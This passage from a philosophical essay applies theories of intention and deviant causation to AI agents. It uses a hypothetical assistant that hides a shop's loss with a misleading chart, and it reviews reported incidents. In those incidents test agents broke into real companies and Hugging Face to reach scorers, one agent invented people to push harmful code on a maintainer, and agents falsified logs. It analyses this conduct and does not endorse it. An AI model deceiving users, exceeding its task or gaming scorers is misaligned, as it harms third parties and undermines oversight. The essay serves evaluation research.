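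The fourth experiment concerned a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing they will kill him. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, to which he is allergic. When the rival died, 34.5 per cent of participants assigned no punishment, compared with 19.5 per cent when he was unharmed. In a second sample, the figures were 45 and 16 per cent. Greater leniency when the rival dies is hard to defend as a considered judgment, since the poisoner did the same thing in both versions and caused no harm in either. Cushman thinks that when a harm occurs, people look for its cause, and if the cause is something other than the poisoner's act, they may never consider what he intended.

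These results help explain why both sides of the moral argument seem attractive, because each fits a judgment that people make. They don't show which judgments are correct. None of the stories includes a deviant chain, since in each one the agent causes the harm directly, something else causes it, or there is no harm. The gunman falls somewhere in between. People would presumably think his shot as wrong as a successful murderer's, but the earlier finding that odd routes reduce blame suggests that they would punish him somewhat less. If something else had caused the stampede just as he fired, some might not punish him at all.

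Judged by belief, desire and causation, the climber looks like a murderer. But Cushman's stories are about people who act, and the climber performed no act that we could call wrong. The three factors are not enough here for the same reason that matching mental causes were not enough for intentional action. He may be to blame for his thoughts, or for carelessness, but not for murder.

The nephew wanted his uncle dead but didn't know he was about to hit him. Robinson explains that murder requires a guilty state of mind about causing death at the time of the conduct that causes it, and the nephew wasn't trying to run anyone over. He may separately be guilty of whatever steps he had taken towards the murder he planned. If he should have stopped driving when he became so agitated, he is responsible for the pedestrian's death in roughly the way Peter is responsible for the girl's, and he would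 be just as responsible if the pedestrian had been a stranger.

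## Judging an AI agent whose harm came about by luck

Suppose the owner of a small shop uses an AI assistant to keep her accounts. The shop lost £8,000 in September, and the assistant sets out to hide this from her. It draws a bar chart of monthly profits but starts the vertical axis at −£10,000 instead of zero, so September's bar rises from the bottom edge, as a profit would, instead of hanging below the zero line. The assistant expects the owner to glance at the bars and conclude that the shop made money.

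The owner ignores how the bars look and reads across from the top of September's bar to the figure on the axis, which ought to expose the trick. But the assistant had to type those figures by hand to move the baseline, and it left out a minus sign by mistake. She sees "8,000" instead of "−8,000" and concludes that the shop made a profit in September. The assistant wanted her to believe this, and because she does, she orders stock she can't afford.

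The case has the same structure as the stampede. The assistant acts to produce an outcome and does produce it, but by a route it never planned. The main difference is that the unplanned link is the assistant's own mistake rather than the pigs. In *Thabo Meli*, too, the attackers' own later act caused the death they thought they had already caused, but they left their victim below the cliff deliberately, whereas the assistant didn't leave out the minus sign deliberately under any description.

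### How the theories judge the chart

Applying the two formal definitions requires some numbers. Suppose the assistant thinks that, if it makes the misleading chart, there is a 0.7 chance that the owner will look only at the bars and believe in a profit, and a 0.3 chance that she will read the axis and discover the loss. Her false belief has a utility of 1 for the assistant, and the work of making the misleading chart has a utility of −0.1. Making an honest chart has a utility of 0 and would certainly reveal the loss. The misleading chart therefore has an expected utility of 0.6, and the honest one 0. But if the owner were going to believe whatever the misleading chart would lead her to believe, no matter which chart she saw, the honest chart would have an expected utility of 0.7, and the assistant would have no reason to make the misleading one.

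| Account | Did the assistant intentionally cause the false belief? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plan matching | No | It planned for the bars to mislead her, and they didn't. |
| Sensitivity | No | If it had wanted her to think the shop broke even, the same slip would still have suggested a profit. |
| Skill | No | Its skill at drawing misleading charts played no part in its success. |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | They don't define this, but it intended the belief and its chart caused it | The definition ignores the route. |
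| Ward and colleagues | No, if its model separates looking at the bars from reading the axis | In its model, an owner who reads the axis discovers the loss. |

The answer about sensitivity is open to doubt. Bishop's condition was about movements, and to extend it to outcomes we have to decide which intentions the assistant might have had instead. If it had wanted the owner to know the truth, it would have let the software label the axis, and she would have learned of the loss. So her belief did depend on whether the assistant wanted to mislead her, though not on which false belief it wanted her to have.

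As with the gunman, the last answer in the table depends on how detailed the agent's model is. If the assistant's model includes a 0.7 chance that the chart will work but nothing about how it would work, Definition 6 implies that the assistant intentionally caused the false belief.

Suppose instead that a fault in the accounting software removes the minus signs from every chart. An honest chart would then have misled the owner too, so the assistant's decision to deceive her made no difference to what she believed. The assistant is like the spy whose submarine never received the signal but entered the minefield anyway. An investigator would therefore need to know whether the mistake was a by-product of the trick or would have happened without it.

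### Whether the assistant deceived her

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief. On this definition, if the assistant's model is detailed enough, the assistant tried to deceive the owner and failed, and she came to believe the same falsehood by accident. The owner would probably say that her assistant had deceived her, but if she learned exactly what had happened, she might agree that the trick hadn't worked.

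A test of AI systems based on this definition can miss attempted deception. Suppose an honest assistant draws a normal chart and leaves out the same minus sign. Neither assistant intentionally causes a false belief, so neither counts as deceptive, although the first was trying to hide a loss. The definition rightly excuses the honest assistant, but a test that recorded only successful deception would give both the same score, so testers also need to record attempts.

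### Which question matters for what

Judging the assistant is easier if we separate what it was trying to do, whether it intentionally caused the owner's false belief, and what it would do again. It was trying to hide a loss. On most of the accounts above, it didn't intentionally cause the false belief. What it would do again depends on facts the story doesn't include, such as whether it hides every loss or only large ones.

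The third question matters most for predicting the assistant's behaviour, and the first matters as evidence about the third. Knowing whether the missing minus sign or the height of the bars misled the owner barely helps predict whether the assistant will try to mislead her next month.

The route does matter for predicting how often the assistant will succeed. Suppose it makes 100 misleading charts, and 40 owners come to believe in a nonexistent profit. The bars misled 25 of them, and missing minus signs misled the other 15, who would otherwise have read the figures correctly. An automatic check on the figures would cut the false beliefs to 25 without making the assistant any more honest. Counting all 40 would therefore overestimate the assistant's skill at deception.

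Blame is more complicated because nobody can fine an assistant, and an owner who wants compensation has to claim it from a person or a company. Suppose the company that supplied the assistant knew that it sometimes hid losses. One of the main dangers the company created was that a customer would act on a false picture of her finances, so the company seems responsible for the owner's losses whichever part of the chart misled her. If the assistant had never tried to hide anything, the company could be responsible at most for supplying a careless product. So what the assistant was trying to do can affect the company's responsibility, but whether its plan worked as intended hardly matters.

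The second question matters if a person was using the assistant as a tool. A dishonest manager might have told it to hide the loss from the owner. He intended her to have the false belief, and she got it by a route that he hadn't planned either. He is in the gunman's position, and the legal rules about unplanned routes would apply to him as usual.

### Agents that reached real organisations

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents being tested on hacking exercises targeted organisations unrelated to the test. In these exercises, an agent has to find a secret that the testers have hidden on another computer.

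The AI company Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's prompts described the environment to its Claude models as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left them connected. The models therefore started with a false belief about what they were attacking. An internal research model broke into a real company's application, later concluded that the company was real, and stopped. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

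Like the nephew, who didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle, the models didn't know at first that their targets were real companies. But the models broke in deliberately, whereas the nephew lost control of his car. They are more like a soldier on a training exercise who fires at what he takes to be a dummy and hits a man. The soldier intentionally fires at the thing in front of him, but he doesn't intentionally shoot a man.

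The soldier is excused only while he believes that the man is a dummy. If he sees that the target is a man and keeps firing, he is shooting a man intentionally, and Opus 4.7 seems to have been in that position. Anthropic says that the model carried on because it assumed that the real company was part of the challenge. That is a mistake about what the exercise allowed, not about whether the target was real. It excuses the model much less, just as the soldier would have much less of an excuse if he thought that the exercise included shooting people.

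The third model, Mythos 5, produced the incident that most resembles a deviant causal chain. It released harmful software to the public, expecting a fictional company's computers to run it. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company that the model didn't know existed. The software sent back that company's login details, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. The first breach wasn't intentional, because the model hadn't planned for its software to reach this company. Using the login details was deliberate, although the model presumably still thought the company was part of the exercise.

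Mythos 5 had also considered that the internet might be real, and had written that releasing the software would be unacceptable if it was. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The nephew in Chisholm's story has no apparent reason to want the pedestrian to be a stranger, but Mythos 5 could continue its task only if its target was simulated. A mistake is a weaker excuse when it permits what the agent was already doing.

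In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models, but it has since revised its account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says that the September assessment contradicts the July account, so we should be cautious about treating the models' false beliefs as the full explanation.

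OpenAI's agents made no comparable mistake about their target when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part. In the transcripts they checked, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and none concluded that it was part of the task. One agent refused to join in.

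Most of these agents targeted Hugging Face as a means to something else. The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about how the test would score them, or access to the scorer, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. They also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. Such an agent intends to break in, but its plan is so vague that there is little in it to compare with what happened, as plan matching requires.

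The agents' main mistake was about the scoring. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, but within hours they had worked out how to generate the secrets they were supposed to capture. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the secrets. They called such a scorer "causal", and expected it to apply a requirement like Davidson's "in the right way". OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so they could have passed by submitting the secrets they had. Their mistake made the attack pointless but no less intentional, just as a burglar who breaks into a house to steal jewels that aren't there still breaks in intentionally.

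The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a case in which luck seems to have prevented harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's human maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. If he had accepted it, the outcome would have been much worse, but the agent would have been trying to do the same thing.

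AISI calls the agent's deception a "by-product" of pursuing its task because nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but this is slightly misleading. The poisoning is a by-product for the indifferent gardener, who would just as readily fill the tank with clean water. The agent, however, invented these people to mislead the maintainer, so on both formal definitions it presumably intended to mislead him as a means of completing its task. Anthropic similarly says that its models weren't pursuing goals of their own in the July incidents, but an agent can intend harm without pursuing a goal of its own, as a hired killer does when he intends his victim's death.

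AISI couldn't determine whether Mythos 5 believed its targets were real or simulated, and called the evidence mixed. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports on a joint review that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. The review found that Mythos 5 continued its attack even after testers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This suggests that the attack didn't depend on believing the target was simulated. But the model's reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated, so it may not have believed the testers.

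### What to count

These incidents are hard to count. AISI found 19 actions in 10 of its 122 runs, but it says they weren't separate incidents, because most came from one agent's sustained activity. Two of the actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had 43 runs in total, so about 21 per cent of its runs included at least one such action. This percentage is also hard to interpret, because some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Anthropic's July disclosure could similarly count as three incidents or six runs, and the attack on Hugging Face as one incident or 700.

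What to count depends on the purpose of the count. Someone who wants to know how much damage AI systems do should count harms and ignore intention. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into suffered a breach, whatever the models believed. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, takes this approach. It classifies the event as an incident on the grounds that a malfunction directly caused unauthorised access.

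Someone who wants to know how often AI agents attempt harmful things should count every attempt, whether or not it succeeded. The AISI case would belong in that count even though it did no known damage. The misleading chart belongs in both the count of attempts and the count of harms. Neither count requires deciding whether the agent caused the harm intentionally. A count of only intentionally caused harms would omit both the AISI case and the cases involving companies that the models believed were simulated.

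A third option is to sort incidents by what the system did, which is useful when its aim is unclear. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a further disclosure in October, in which Anthropic divided unwanted actions into four types. In one case, a small Claude model used a police website to submit a false tip about a murder, claiming to remember a man who fitted the description. The statement was certainly false, but to call it attempted deception, we would need to know whether the model was trying to make the police believe it or only trying to complete a form.

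### Evidence that an agent planned the route

Testers can look for an agent's plan by blocking one route and running the case again. In the chart case, they could give the assistant software that always starts the axis at zero. If the assistant is trying to hide the loss, it will probably look for another way, such as leaving out September. Paul attributes this kind of commitment to the murderous gardener.

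The testers could then restore the original software and tell the assistant in advance that a program will correct any wrong figures on the axis. The assistant should change its approach if it had been relying on the missing minus sign, but draw much the same chart as before if omitting it was only a slip. An assistant that adapts to the first change but not to the second was probably relying on the bars. The testers should also try an irrelevant restriction, such as a ban on red bars, to check that the assistant doesn't change its approach after every new instruction.

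A second kind of rerun makes the outcome certain in advance, as Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition requires. The testers could tell the assistant that the owner already believes September was profitable and that no chart will change her mind. If it then draws an honest chart, it probably raised the bars in the original run to mislead her. If it still moves the baseline, it may just draw charts that way out of habit.

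Ward and colleagues tried something similar with a medical question. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it told him to take the aspirin. They conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance. This is plausible, although the extra sentence also changed which advice would be most useful. Even if they are right, such a test identifies only the outcome an agent intends, not how it planned to bring that outcome about. The assistant would presumably respond the same way whether it was relying on the bars or the missing minus sign.

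Real incidents sometimes include these tests by accident. One agent coordinating work on the OpenAI message board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own task. Wijk and colleagues report that it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no such connection, which suggests that it had wanted access only as a means. In some of the AISI runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that it couldn't finish without going beyond the task. But in others it went beyond the task even though it had the instructions it needed, so the lack of a permitted route can't fully explain what it did.

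Kumari reports that Anthropic, in its October analysis, replayed the attempted attack on the open-source project from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. This is good evidence about what Mythos 5 would do if it reached that point again, but it doesn't show how often it would get there.

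The investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't run such tests because they had no access to the main model involved. They learned a great deal about what the agents had been trying to do, but much less about what the agents would do again. Their agreed questions also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigations should establish this.

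Reruns also can't fully explain the original run, because an agent that usually relies on one route may have relied on another this time. Written reasoning is useful because it comes from the run in question. If the assistant had written that a low baseline would make the loss look like a gain, and nothing about the minus sign, we would have direct evidence that it planned the bars and that the sign was a slip.

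But written reasoning may justify a decision instead of explaining it, as Mythos 5's reasoning about simulations seems to have done. The record can also be unreliable. The agents in the Hugging Face attack thought the scorer would check how they got their answers, so they had a motive to disguise it. They looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, though the ones the investigators found were all small tests. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone was recording it. An agent that expected people to read its reasoning might be less open.

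The amount of material is another problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The model was also one of the two known to have taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Whether AI systems have intentions

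All of this assumes that AI systems can try to do things, which many researchers are reluctant to say. As Ward and colleagues note, Shanahan warns against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". Others write only that a system behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive", or define lying for language models without mentioning intention.

If the assistant has no intentions, the problem of deviance doesn't seem to arise. The climber's story is puzzling because his desire causes a matching movement in the wrong way. If a machine has no desires, beliefs or commitments, nothing in it can cause a matching outcome, in the right way or the wrong way. On this view, the misleading chart is a product defect, and it makes no sense to ask whether the assistant deceived the owner intentionally.

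Ward and colleagues reply that their behavioural definition avoids the dispute, because we can test whether a system meets it without knowing whether the system has a mind. It matters to the owner whether the assistant stops distorting charts once her belief is settled, whatever is going on inside the assistant.

The reply works, but a thermostat also passes the test, since it wouldn't turn on the heating if the room were guaranteed to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may apply to a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more the system behaves like a rational agent. So passing the test shows that an outcome helps to explain what a system does, which is enough for predicting its behaviour, but it doesn't show that the system has intentions in the sense that matters to Davidson or Anscombe.

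We can distinguish planned routes from lucky ones without assuming that a system has a mind. Suppose a chess program sets a trap. Its opponent sees and avoids it, but then loses because he touches the wrong piece. The program selected its move because of what would follow if he fell for the trap, but it won for a different reason. Similarly, the assistant selected its chart for the effect its bars would have, but the owner formed her false belief for a different reason.

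Blame is harder to separate from questions about minds. If the objection is right, the assistant doesn't deserve blame, just as the chess program doesn't deserve praise. But the company that supplied the assistant can still be responsible, and the owner has just as much reason to stop trusting the assistant's charts.
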